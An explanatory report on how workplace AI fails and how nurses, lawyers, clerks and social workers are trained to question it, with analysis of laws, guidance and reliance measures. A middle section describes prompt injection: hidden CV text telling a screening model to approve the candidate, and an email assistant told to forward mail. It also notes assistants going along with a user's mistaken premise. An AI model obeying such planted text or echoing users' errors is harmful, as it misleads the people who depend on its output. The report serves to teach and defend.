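# How frontline workers are taught to question workplace AI, and whether it works

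## Workplace AI, how it fails, and what it means to trust it

Many people now use artificial intelligence in jobs that have nothing to do with building it. Nurses see risk scores on the ward computer, lawyers ask chatbots questions, social workers use software to write up their visits, and clerks let a program handle part of their inbox. Frontline workers like these use AI to do their jobs, while others design, buy and secure it. The systems are sometimes wrong, and outsiders can sometimes manipulate them, so employers and professional bodies ask workers to question what the systems produce. AI literacy courses try to teach the knowledge and skills needed to do this.

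Workplace AI use varies by occupation. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year. The publisher Elsevier's *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026) reports that 41% of nurses and 57% of physicians used AI regularly, and that 68% of the clinicians who answered said their AI training was insufficient. Lawyers have adopted AI faster. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62%, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) puts use at 83% in a survey of more than 700 lawyers.

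### Four kinds of tool

A risk score turns the data in a patient's record into a number, and an alert sounds when the number crosses a set line. A deterioration alert, for example, should warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a nurse with too many patients measures a blood pressure at two o'clock but doesn't type it in until four. For two hours the score is based on the old reading and no alert sounds. The late entry caused the error, and the nurse at the bedside is best placed to notice it, because they can see that the patient is grey and breathing fast, which a colleague watching only the screen cannot.

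Nurses have complained of a similar problem with acuity scores, which rate how much nursing care a patient needs. In a survey of more than 2,300 nurses by the union NNU, half said their employers used such scores, and 69% of those nurses said their own assessments differed from the computer's (Advisory Board, 2024). The scores depend on nurses charting in real time, which the nurses called unrealistic with their patient loads. The survey was run by a union and is more than two years old, and it does not establish whether the nurses or the scores were right when they differed. Still, any score that draws on the record will miss whatever nurses have not yet charted.

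Chat assistants answer questions typed in ordinary language. They run on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Legal research is the most common use of AI among the Texas attorneys. Suppose one of them asks whether a tenant can still recover a deposit after a deadline has passed, and gets back a confident paragraph citing three cases. The model has produced a likely combination of words, so a plausible case name may not belong to a real case. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales and their clerks and support staff, lists made-up cases, citations and quotations among the known errors, along with misleading accounts of how real law applies. Many assistants now search for sources before answering,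 which should make invented cases rarer but does less to prevent citations of real cases that don't support the point. The lawyer can catch either problem by looking up and reading the case. If the lawyer doesn't, the next people who could catch it are the opponent, the clerk and the judge, and by then the document is before the court.

Drafting software writes the first version of a document that a worker will sign. In social care, it is often a transcription tool, or "ambient scribe", which records and transcribes a conversation, then summarises it into a case note or statutory assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied these tools through 39 interviews with social workers and senior managers in 17 local authorities, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. In *Scribe and prejudice?*,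 Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, described errors that social workers had caught, including gibberish around names and false reports of suicidal thoughts.

A mother tells the social worker that she is exhausted and cannot go on like this, and the AI's draft note records suicidal thoughts. The tool may have transcribed a phrase wrongly, or it may have drawn a wrong inference from a correct transcript when summarizing. The social worker was in the room and can correct the error if she reads the draft while she still remembers the visit. The mother could also spot it if someone shows her the note. A manager or a court that opens the file six months later has only the note.

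*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retells a similar case reported by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, had agreed to let an AI scribe document her appointment with a urologist. After surgery she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor, which said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and gave this as a possible cause of earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. Green had the most to lose from the error, and she caught it only by luck. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not determine exactly how the claim had got in.

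*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) gives a better idea of how often this happens than a single case can, though only for a prototype. The system drafted care notes from recordings in Austrian nursing homes, and every summary contained both useful information and inaccurate or irrelevant content. Workers using it would lose useful information if they discarded the drafts, but they would need to read them before signing.

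Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending a message or moving a file, as well as producing text. A clerk in a court office might have an agent that reads the incoming mail, answers routine queries and forwards the rest. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists prioritising emails among the potentially useful tasks for AI. If a request to postpone tomorrow's hearing arrives in a long, rambling message and the agent files it as routine, the clerk never sees it. The first person to notice the error may be the party who turns up to a hearing they thought they had moved. Somebody has to act on a score, an answer or a draft before it has any effect, but an agent may already have acted by itself, unless the employer has set it to ask for approval first.

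### Ordinary failures and deliberate ones

In all of these examples the system went wrong without anyone wanting it to. Such failures take recognisable forms, called failure modes. A hallucination is false content that a generative model presents as fact, like the non-existent case or the mushrooms. An omission leaves out something that should be there, as when the summary doesn't mention the allergy, or the bruise that the child mentioned in passing. A wrong score puts a sick patient in the low-risk group or a stable one in the high-risk group. An assistant may also agree with a user's mistake. If a lawyer asks for authorities on "the two-year time limit" when the limit is three years, the assistant may give a fluent answer that assumes the limit is two years.

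Some of these failures are harder to catch than others. A worker can look up a hallucinated claim because it is there on the page, but will notice an omission only if they know what was said or what ought to be there. When the AI agrees with a worker's mistake, the answer confirms what they already believed and gives them no reason to look further. Parker adds that a social worker might find it harder to spot a slight but persistent gender bias in a summariser than factual errors. That seems right, because each note can look acceptable by itself, and the pattern appears only to someone who compares many of them.

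Other failures are caused deliberately. An adversarial input is material made to cause an AI system to misbehave. The kind that matters most for office work is prompt injection, in which the AI follows instructions contained in text it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the system adds each candidate's CV to that instruction as material to assess. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The model receives the developer's instruction and the CV as a single piece of text, so it may follow the candidate's instruction too.

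Text that a computer can read but people cannot see is called white text, after its simplest form, white letters on a white page. It can carry a prompt injection, but an instruction in plain black type works just as well in an email that no human opens. The attacker can also be the user rather than a third party. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, mentions a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar by typing to it. His other example is an email assistant that receives a message addressed to it, telling it to forward correspondence.

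Older software had a similar weakness: attackers could type database commands into a form, and the database would carry them out. Programmers fixed this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C argues that the same fix won't work for a language model, because it has no separate channels for instructions and data and only predicts what text comes next. Developers can lower the risk by training models to prioritize the developers' instructions, or by marking outside text as such, but he thinks the risk may never be removed. He advises limiting what a successful attack could achieve, so that a system that reads email from strangers has no powers its owner would refuse to give a stranger.

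That advice is for people who build and buy systems, and a clerk cannot carry it out. A clerk or judge who reads a document closely on screen will not see white text, but can notice a mismatch, such as a glowing summary of a thin CV, if they have read the CV. When an agent acts on mail the worker has not opened, the worker cannot make this comparison. It therefore seems doubtful that lessons about hallucination carry over to prompt injection without further teaching, because catching a hallucination means looking for a false statement, while catching an injection means looking for signs that someone else has been instructing the AI.

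### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later research on AI still builds on, separates trust from reliance, though discussions of workplace AI often conflate them. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. A nurse may trust a tool but have no time to open it, and a caseworker may distrust a tool but use it because the employer requires it. A questionnaire on trust is therefore weak evidence of what people do at work, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same criticism of research on decisions with AI.

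Users can err by accepting wrong output (overreliance) or rejecting correct output (underreliance). The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 separated the misuse of automation (overreliance) from its disuse (neglect or underuse). Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

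Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough independent checking. It is one cause of overreliance, but overreliance can also occur without it. For example, a lawyer who carefully checks an AI's answer but misses a subtle error has overrelied on the answer without showing automation bias.

Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set alarms without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating. An alert detects 9 of them, but also goes off for one in ten of the other 990, which makes 99 false alarms. Only one alert in twelve is for a patient who is deteriorating. A nurse who grows reluctant to run to these alerts is responding reasonably to the tool, but her reluctance will sooner or later harm a patient. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for managers and designers automating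 a job without due regard for the people left doing it, and they held that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. Training nurses therefore can't remove some of the causes of misuse and disuse.

The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting output when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. This takes more than the right overall level of trust. Suppose that 90 of 100 drafted notes are sound and 10 contain a serious error. A social worker who has correctly learned that the tool is about 90% reliable, but rejects 10 notes at random, will on average accept 9 bad notes and reject 9 good ones, making 18 misjudgements. A colleague who signs every note makes only 10 misjudgements. Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, from resolution, which is how finely that trust follows differences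 in capability. They add specificity, which includes trusting one function of a system more than another. For example, a social worker might have good reason to trust the transcript but little reason to trust the summary.

Blanket distrust means rejecting or doubting all AI output, whatever its quality. It is easy to mistake for good judgement. If an examiner shows trainees only faulty AI-written notes, a trainee who rejects everything gets the same full marks as one who can recognise the faults. To distinguish between them, the examiner has to include sound notes and count how many each trainee wrongly rejects. Psychologists call the ability to tell sound notes from faulty ones "sensitivity", and a general tendency to accept or reject "response bias".

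### Checking, overriding and probing

"Questioning" an AI system can mean several activities. One is checking, which means comparing an output with something independent of it, such as the law report, the patient, or one's own memory of the visit. Checking takes time, and nobody seems sure how much is enough. Parker reports that the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study spent anywhere from a few minutes to hours on it, which reduces the time the tool was meant to save.

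An override is a decision to act against a recommendation or alert. It may follow a check or only a hunch, and it is not necessarily the safe choice. Tajima (2026) simulates nurses' decisions in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. In the simulation, a nurse errs if she follows the AI when it is wrong or overrides it when her own judgement is wrong. A count of overrides therefore means little until someone establishes which were correct.

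Probing is deliberately giving a system inputs to find out where it fails. It tests the tool itself, whereas checking tests the note at hand. For example, a social worker might act out a visit with a colleague, mention an allergy once and quickly, and then look for it in the draft. Probing becomes red teaming when it has set targets, a record of the attempts and a way of judging the findings. Staged trials can miss requirements that emerge in real use. Koeszegi's project began with four mock care conversations and went on to record 40 real ones, and practice in the homes brought out requirements that the earlier stages had not. Probing can also do harm if a worker tries it on a live system with real clients' data.

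Three questions need answers. The first is what frontline workers are taught about these failures, and whether it goes beyond an instruction to check everything. The second is whether the teaching makes them better at telling good output from bad, or only more suspicious of all of it. The third is whether workers who test the systems themselves find important faults that others have missed, and whether the testing is worth the risk.

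## What laws, professional guidance and courses teach

Laws, professional guidance and course outlines show what workers are meant to learn, but not what they have learned. A court may include hallucination in its training while its clerks click through the slides without reading them, and a good ward manager may teach new nurses more about a risk score than any published document contains. If nearly all the documents leave a topic out, though, much of the training probably does too, because people who write courses tend to start from documents like these.

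### The duty to train staff in Europe

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) describes the European Union as the only place where employers across the whole economy have a binding duty to develop their staff's AI literacy. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act places this duty on both the "providers" who develop AI systems and the "deployers" who use them, so it applies to a law firm that buys a chatbot as well as to the company that made it.

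The first version of the EU AI Act's literacy requirement applied from February 2025. It required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf (quoted in Whittaker, *AI literacy*). Neither the Act nor the European Commission defined what level was sufficient.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this wording from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still take account of what their staff already know, the context in which staff will use the system, and the people they will use it on. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that strict obligations would not suit every type of organisation and would burden smaller firms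 in particular.

The amendment removes less than it may seem to, because the old wording asked only for best efforts. Suppose a council shows every employee the same half-hour video. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether the staff who watched it knew enough. A regulator would now find that question much harder to pursue, but could still ask why a receptionist who uses a chatbot and a caseworker who scores families for risk got the same video. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects employers to document their training and awareness programmes, without having to certify any individual's competence.

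Article 26(2) of the Act sets stricter and more specific competence and training requirements for organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The amendment kept these requirements but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until then, only the Act's general duty in Article 4 applies to training on these systems. That duty can still require more training where a system has serious consequences for people, but it does not specify what the training must achieve.

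The Act also leaves open what training should cover. In May 2025, before the amendment, the European Commission published questions and answers on Article 4. According to the National Law Review's summary, staff should learn what AI is, how it works, which AI their organisation uses, and what its opportunities and dangers are. The Commission added that asking staff to read a system's instructions might well not be enough.

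*AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives more detail. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the organisation's own systems and their specific risks, and ending with training for particular roles. Employers don't have to use a standard course, get an outside certificate or appoint an AI officer. But the regulator advises them to record each course's content, length and participants, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives, but offers no method for doing so.

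Velasco and colleagues think this gives training companies a strong incentive to sell courses that look compliant without testing whether anyone learned anything. They also argue that corporate training mostly aims at productivity, while the law is meant to ensure that people understand how systems fail. A clerk can get better at writing prompts without getting better at noticing misleading answers. They found no published evidence that any programme achieves what Article 4 requires, and they would delay certificates until someone has validated a way to measure the learning. They propose their own framework, in which workers get deeper training when their use of AI has greater consequences, but their objection to untested courses does not depend on it.

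### The US Labor Department's framework

The United States has no such general duty. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued an AI Literacy Framework on 13 February as voluntary guidance for state agencies, job centres, colleges and others who design training. It has five content areas: how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output, and how to use it responsibly. Under its seven principles for delivery, trainers should let people practise on real tasks, fit the lessons to the job, build human skills such as critical thinking, and deal with obstacles such as poor internet access. They should also offer routes to further learning, prepare the managers and mentors who support workers, and keep the material up to date.

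The U.S. Department of Labor introduces hallucination as part of how AI works. Output can sound confident and still be wrong, so workers should verify it and avoid overreliance. Its guidance on evaluating output is more useful because it tells workers to check facts against trusted sources and to look for missing steps, faulty assumptions and incomplete answers. It also asks workers to apply more scrutiny where the stakes are higher, but it does not help them judge which outputs are more likely to be wrong. They would need to know this too to decide where to spend their time.

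The Department concentrates on generative AI because it considers these tools the most widespread and transformative. This focus makes sense for office work but leaves a gap for nurses. The framework lists risk assessments as one use of AI but does not explain how they fail. A nurse trained on it would learn to check an AI-drafted note, but not that entering a blood pressure reading two hours late can stop an alert from sounding.

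The framework's security advice is that workers should know what information they must not enter into an AI tool and how to prevent accidental disclosure. The Department does not mention prompt injection (instructions that someone else has written into a document, for example) or any other adversarial input. When it tells workers to avoid "misleading prompts", it means their own unclear instructions.

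The emphasis on hands-on practice is promising. The Department suggests exercises with poorly written prompts, as well as side-by-side comparisons of AI output with the worker's own work or someone else's. These comparisons could teach a caseworker a lot if the trainer included both sound drafts and ones with serious errors, but the framework does not ask for that. If the class tries the tool only on easy tasks, which it does well, they may learn mainly to trust it.

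### The guidance for courts, lawyers and nurses

Courts have some of the most specific rules for their own staff. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance covers clerks and other support staff as well as judges. It is still the current version, according to the judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026 to complement the guidance.

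The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) sets out a policy that requires all judges, and all other employees with computer access, to take an initial course and continuing training. Nobody may use generative AI for court work until they have finished the initial course, whereas Article 4 has never made access to a tool depend on training.

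American court clerks can also take a free course, AI Literacy for Courts. The State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly* describes more than 20 videos, webinars, reports, guidance documents and quizzes. Eight are for everyone, and the rest are for particular roles, including clerks, court reporters and interpreters.

For lawyers, the main national document is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, which applies the profession's existing ethics rules to generative AI. It is advisory, and states set their own rules. In February 2025, the ethics committee in Texas issued an opinion that addressed many of the same issues. In June 2026, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) adopted a rule that lets lawyers use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it, but requires them to review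 those papers carefully.

Nursing has less guidance that sets out what to teach. The American Nurses Association's 2022 position statement covers ethics. It says that AI should support a nurse's knowledge and skill without replacing them, and that nurses stay accountable for their practice even when technology fails. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that organisations running hospitals and clinics train staff according to their roles, monitor how well their AI tools work, and report safety events involving AI.

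The table compares the general, court and legal sources. The entries for AI Literacy for Courts come from its published description.

| Topic | U.S. Department of Labor | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025 guidance | New York State Unified Court System, 2025 policy | AI Literacy for Courts | American Bar Association, Opinion 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
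| Automation bias or overreliance | Warns against overreliance | Requires checking, but does not discuss the bias | AI must not replace human judgement | Lists human oversight | Warns against uncritical reliance |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail | Lists data privacy | Yes, in detail |
| Adversarial input | No | White text, briefly | No | Not listed | No |
| Practice on wrong outputs | Not specifically | No | Not specified | Not listed | No, but describes testing a tool on a sample |
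| How to report a fault | Workers should know how to report issues | Data leaks and security breaches only | No | Not listed | Duty to correct errors put before a court |
| Test of skill | No | No | Completion of a course | Knowledge-check questions | No |

### Errors, and how much to check

Every source in the table covers hallucination, but they disagree about how much checking it calls for. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary requires staff to check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before they use or rely on it, and New York requires a thorough review of any content that a generative tool produces. The American Bar Association instead makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found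 them accurate, they would not necessarily have to read every remaining contract.

That is closer to calibrated reliance than a rule to check everything, and a busy lawyer is more likely to follow it. But a small sample can miss an uncommon error. Suppose the tool gets one summary in 50 wrong. A lawyer who checks 20 summaries has about a two in three chance of finding no errors, and about ten of the next 500 will be wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the lawyer will use the summaries. The opinion is right to tie checking to the task, but a lawyer following it would need to know that 20 good summaries are only weak evidence that the rest are good.

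The English and Welsh judges also limit the work by choosing tasks where an error would be easy to see. They consider AI tools useful for finding material that the user would recognise as correct but does not have to hand, and poor for finding new information that the user cannot verify. For example, a clerk who asks a chatbot for the wording of a late-filing rule she already knows will probably notice a wrong answer, but she probably won't if she asks about an area of law she has never worked in. She can apply this test before she types anything, and it takes her no time.

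Some of the other advice is less durable. The judges' guidance lists signs that a document may have come from an AI tool, such as unfamiliar citations, American spelling, or a leftover chatbot refusal. These signs might prompt a judge to ask a litigant what checks they have made, but they are weak evidence of whether the document is correct, and they change as the tools change. The same guidance states that public chatbots do not produce convincing legal analysis, a judgement about the models of 2025. New York's list of approved products describes tools running on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Workers who learn to look for the typical mistakes of one generation of models may feel safe when newer models stop making them.

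Clerks also see errors from AI that other people have used. A chatbot may be the only source of advice for litigants without a lawyer. The judiciary in England and Wales suggests asking these litigants what checks they have made, if any, and telling them that they are responsible for what they submit to the court. The National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, has a guide for clerks, law librarians and self-help staff called *How to talk to your court users about AI*. It encourages them to welcome the public's questions about AI and treat them as a chance to educate, while following their court's policy on the difference between legal information and legal advice.

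Automation bias gets much less attention than hallucination. The Labor Department warns against overreliance, and New York says AI must not replace human judgement, but neither explains why careful people accept wrong output or what might help. A clerk who has read twenty accurate summaries in a row will find it hard to read the next one as suspiciously, even if she has been told she is accountable for it. The nurses' position statement has the same limitation, since a nurse can accept full responsibility for acting on a risk score and still not know when to doubt it.

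### Confidential information

These documents cover confidentiality as often as hallucination, and their instructions on it are usually more concrete. The judiciary in England and Wales asks its staff to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". It also asks them to turn off the chat history where they can, refuse an app's requests for access to information on their phone, and use work devices.

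New York bars its staff from uploading any document filed in court to a public AI tool, even if the document is already public. An upload could make exposure permanent if a judge later seals the case or if someone failed to black out a sensitive detail. The American Bar Association requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type. It does not accept a standard paragraph in the engagement letter as consent.

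Confidentiality may get this much detail partly because it is easier to teach. Courts, law firms and hospitals had confidentiality rules long before chatbots, and a clerk can obey "do not upload filed documents" without judging whether an answer is good. A manager can also check whether the clerk obeyed. Recognising a subtly wrong summary takes knowledge of the subject and time to read the original, which a short instruction can't provide.

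### Manipulated documents

Among the sources in the table, only the guidance from the judiciary in England and Wales covers text planted to manipulate an AI system. Its glossary defines white text and lists hidden instructions to a language model as one use, and a short passage mentions white text again alongside deepfakes and forged evidence. Staff learn that the trick exists and that it makes their personal responsibility more important, but not how to find hidden text, what a manipulated summary might look like, or whom to tell if they suspect one.

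The guidance also says judges must always read the underlying documents, and this rule may protect them more. A judge who has read a witness statement can notice when the AI's summary omits the statement's most damaging paragraph, whether because of a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. The rule does not help a clerk whose software sorts incoming messages before the clerk has read them.

The courts have also taken precautions that don't depend on what staff know. Judges in England and Wales may use only approved tools, with web access disabled, according to *England*, an October 2026 article in Scottish Legal News. That should keep out instructions planted on websites, but instructions in a document filed by one of the parties would still reach the tool.

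The omission of prompt injection elsewhere is striking because the American sources do cover other kinds of deception and security. AI Literacy for Courts covers deepfake evidence, which is meant to fool the people in the courtroom, whereas prompt injection targets their software. Since 2023, New York has required its lawyers to take some continuing education in cybersecurity, privacy and data protection, which could include prompt injection but doesn't have to. Even the framework that Velasco and colleagues propose lists malfunction, drift and bias among the things that overseers of high-risk systems should recognise, but not manipulation by outsiders. Much of the guidance may have grown out of earlier concerns about accuracy and privacy, and the people who wrote it may regard attacks as a matter for the IT department, which will not usually know that a summary has left out something important.

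### Practice, reporting and tests

None of the sources in the table describes an exercise in which workers sort sound outputs from faulty ones and then find out how they did. The judges' guidance is a document to read, although the Judicial College, which trains judges in England and Wales, also offers sessions in person and online. New York's policy requires a course but does not describe what happens in it.

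Hands-on sessions can have different aims. NCSC's *Building AI readiness & literacy with in-person workshops* describes a day-long workshop for leaders and others at the Dallas County Clerk's Office in Texas. Participants learned the basics of AI, discussed its risks and opportunities in the courts, and used AI tools to draft guiding principles and an internal policy that the office could use. But they were mostly there to plan how the office would adopt AI, and the published account mentions no exercise on finding errors. The clerks who will later process filings with these tools need a different kind of session.

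Courses for people who help the public with benefits are harder to find. The nearest may be The Open University's eight free courses on AI and the law, developed with Citizens Advice, a British charity that advises people on benefits, debt and housing. Learners choose the courses that suit their role, though the university recommends that everyone start with the one on understanding generative AI. Advisers who check whether a client can claim a benefit do similar work to the officials who decide claims, but the officials may also have to work with a score or recommendation that the advisers never see.

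Guidance on reporting is limited outside health care. In England and Wales, court staff who accidentally disclose private information must tell their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report a data incident if the information was personal. The 2025 guidance has no similar route for wrong output. If a clerk finds that the office's summarising tool keeps dropping the last pages of long files, the guidance has no instruction to report the fault to anyone who could fix it. The 2026 position statement may help, since it sets up a steering group to oversee AI tools and provide a route for escalating concerns. In New York, the policy directs judges' ethical questions to an advisory committee but provides no channel for reporting a faulty output.

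The Joint Commission's guidance is the strongest on this point. It encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially, much as they already report medication errors and near misses, so that other hospitals can learn from them. If a nurse finds that an alert did not go off because charting was late, her discovery matters beyond her own ward. Whether she reports it will depend on how easy her hospital makes reporting and whether she recognises the missed alert as a failure of the AI.

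In practice, tests of skill are the rarest feature of this training. AI Literacy for Courts has knowledge-check questions, which can show whether a clerk knows that AI sometimes invents cases, but not whether she could pick out an invented case without also flagging real ones. In Britain, a government-backed scheme of short courses aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. Velasco and colleagues report that the scheme assesses the courses against a national benchmark, and that workers who complete them earn a digital badge to signal their competence to employers. The benchmark may well improve the courses, but the badge shows an employer only that the worker finished one. Lawyers' continuing education also often gives credit for hours, including in the courses that judges sometimes order after a lawyer has filed invented citations.

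## When selective checking beats accepting or rejecting everything

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a lesson on AI errors, and the share of wrong recommendations they accept falls from 50% to 31%. The nurses may have got better at recognising wrong recommendations, or they may be rejecting more recommendations overall, including correct ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

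### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a nurse judges how convincing each recommendation looks. Right recommendations look more convincing on average, but some wrong ones look convincing too, and some right ones look odd. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which depends on what she knows and what she checks. Her response bias is how convincing a recommendation must look before she accepts it.

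Two rates are enough to estimate both. Call the share of right recommendations she accepts H (for "hits"), and the share of wrong ones she accepts F (for "false alarms"). Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 16% into about −1. A d′ ("d-prime") of 0 means she accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often, and a higher d′ means she separates them better. A negative criterion means she leans towards accepting, and a positive one means she leans towards rejecting. For convenience, the formulas assume that her impressions of right recommendations vary as much as her impressions of wrong ones, which may not be true.

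A nurse who accepts 83.5% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 0.97. If a lesson only makes her stricter, moving her criterion to zero, she will accept 31% of wrong recommendations but only 69% of right ones, replacing some overreliance with underreliance. If a lesson instead raises her d′ to about 1.46, she can accept 31% of wrong recommendations and still accept 83.5% of right ones. On a test made up entirely of wrong recommendations, she would score the same after either lesson.

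Overall accuracy can also hide the difference, so *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends separating sensitivity from the criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI skills that places true but surprising statements beside the errors. Candidates must correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

Such a test needs many items to measure one person well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.25 for d′ in an example with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones. With ten of each, the error would be about three times as large, so a short quiz could easily miss a real improvement in one clerk. An employer could still learn something by pooling the results of a whole class.

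### An example with nurses

The figures for the nurse above come from *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), an experiment with 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses. The clinicians accepted 568 of 680 right recommendations (83.5%) and 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%). Since z(0.835) is about 0.97 and z(0.5) is 0, their d′ was about 0.97, which means they could tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent. Their criterion was about −0.49, which means they leaned towards accepting. Someone with that d′ who saw a right and a wrong recommendation side by side should pick the right one about three times in four.

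In these figures, 50 decisions that participants failed to record in time count as rejections. Without them, d′ rises to about 1.08 and the criterion falls to about −0.58, which doesn't change the overall result much.

The researchers had made the AI right only 47.6% of the time, so participants would have made the right decision 47.6% of the time by accepting everything and 52.4% of the time by rejecting everything. They got 66% right, so even a modest ability to tell when the AI was right led to better decisions than either approach.

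With a better AI, people who behaved the same way would make fewer right decisions than if they accepted every recommendation. The table shows the share of decisions they would get right if they still accepted 83.5% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones.

| How people decide | AI right 47.6% of the time | AI right 75% | AI right 95% | AI right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 47.6% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
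| Reject everything | 52.4% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Decide as the participants did | 66% | 75% | 82% | 83% |

If an AI that is right 95% of the time made 1,000 recommendations, people who behaved like this would catch 25 of the 50 wrong ones but also reject about 156 of the 950 right ones. If rejecting a right recommendation is as bad as accepting a wrong one, their judgement is no better than accepting everything once the AI is right about 75% of the time.

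Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a signal detection model to show that people do better by leaning towards acceptance when the AI is more accurate than they are, and towards scepticism when they are more accurate. They also analysed ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they took its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and in 20% of those where it was wrong. By the formulas above, that is a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6. The comparison with the nurses is loose, because Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that workers everywhere accept too much and need to be taught suspicion. In the hotel review task, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have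 done better simply by taking more of its advice.

### What errors and checks cost

Counting right decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true at work. If a nurse wrongly rejects a warning, a patient may die, whereas if a clerk wrongly rejects a good draft, she loses twenty minutes. Compared with accepting everything, scrutiny pays when:

e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·G

Here e is the AI's error rate, d (not d′) is the share of errors the worker catches, and L is the loss from a missed error. The left side is the average loss that checking prevents per output. On the right, c is the cost of each check, f is the share of good output that the worker rejects, and G is the loss from each such rejection.

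Suppose a caseworker catches half of the errors in AI drafts and rejects 16.5% of the good drafts, as the participants did with recommendations. Each check takes 5 minutes, a missed error takes 10 hours to fix, and a wrong rejection wastes half an hour. If 5% of drafts are wrong, checking saves an average of 15 minutes per draft and uses just under 10 on checks and wrong rejections, so it is worth doing. If 1% are wrong, it saves 3 minutes and still uses about 10. The break-even error rate is a little over 3%.

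Even if checking took no time or money, it would be worthwhile only if the benefit of catching errors outweighed the harm of wrongly rejecting correct answers. With the participants' figures, a missed error must do about 6 times as much harm as a wrong rejection when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and about 33 times as much when it is wrong 1% of the time. Many decisions in nursing and child protection probably meet that threshold, but a lot of office work doesn't.

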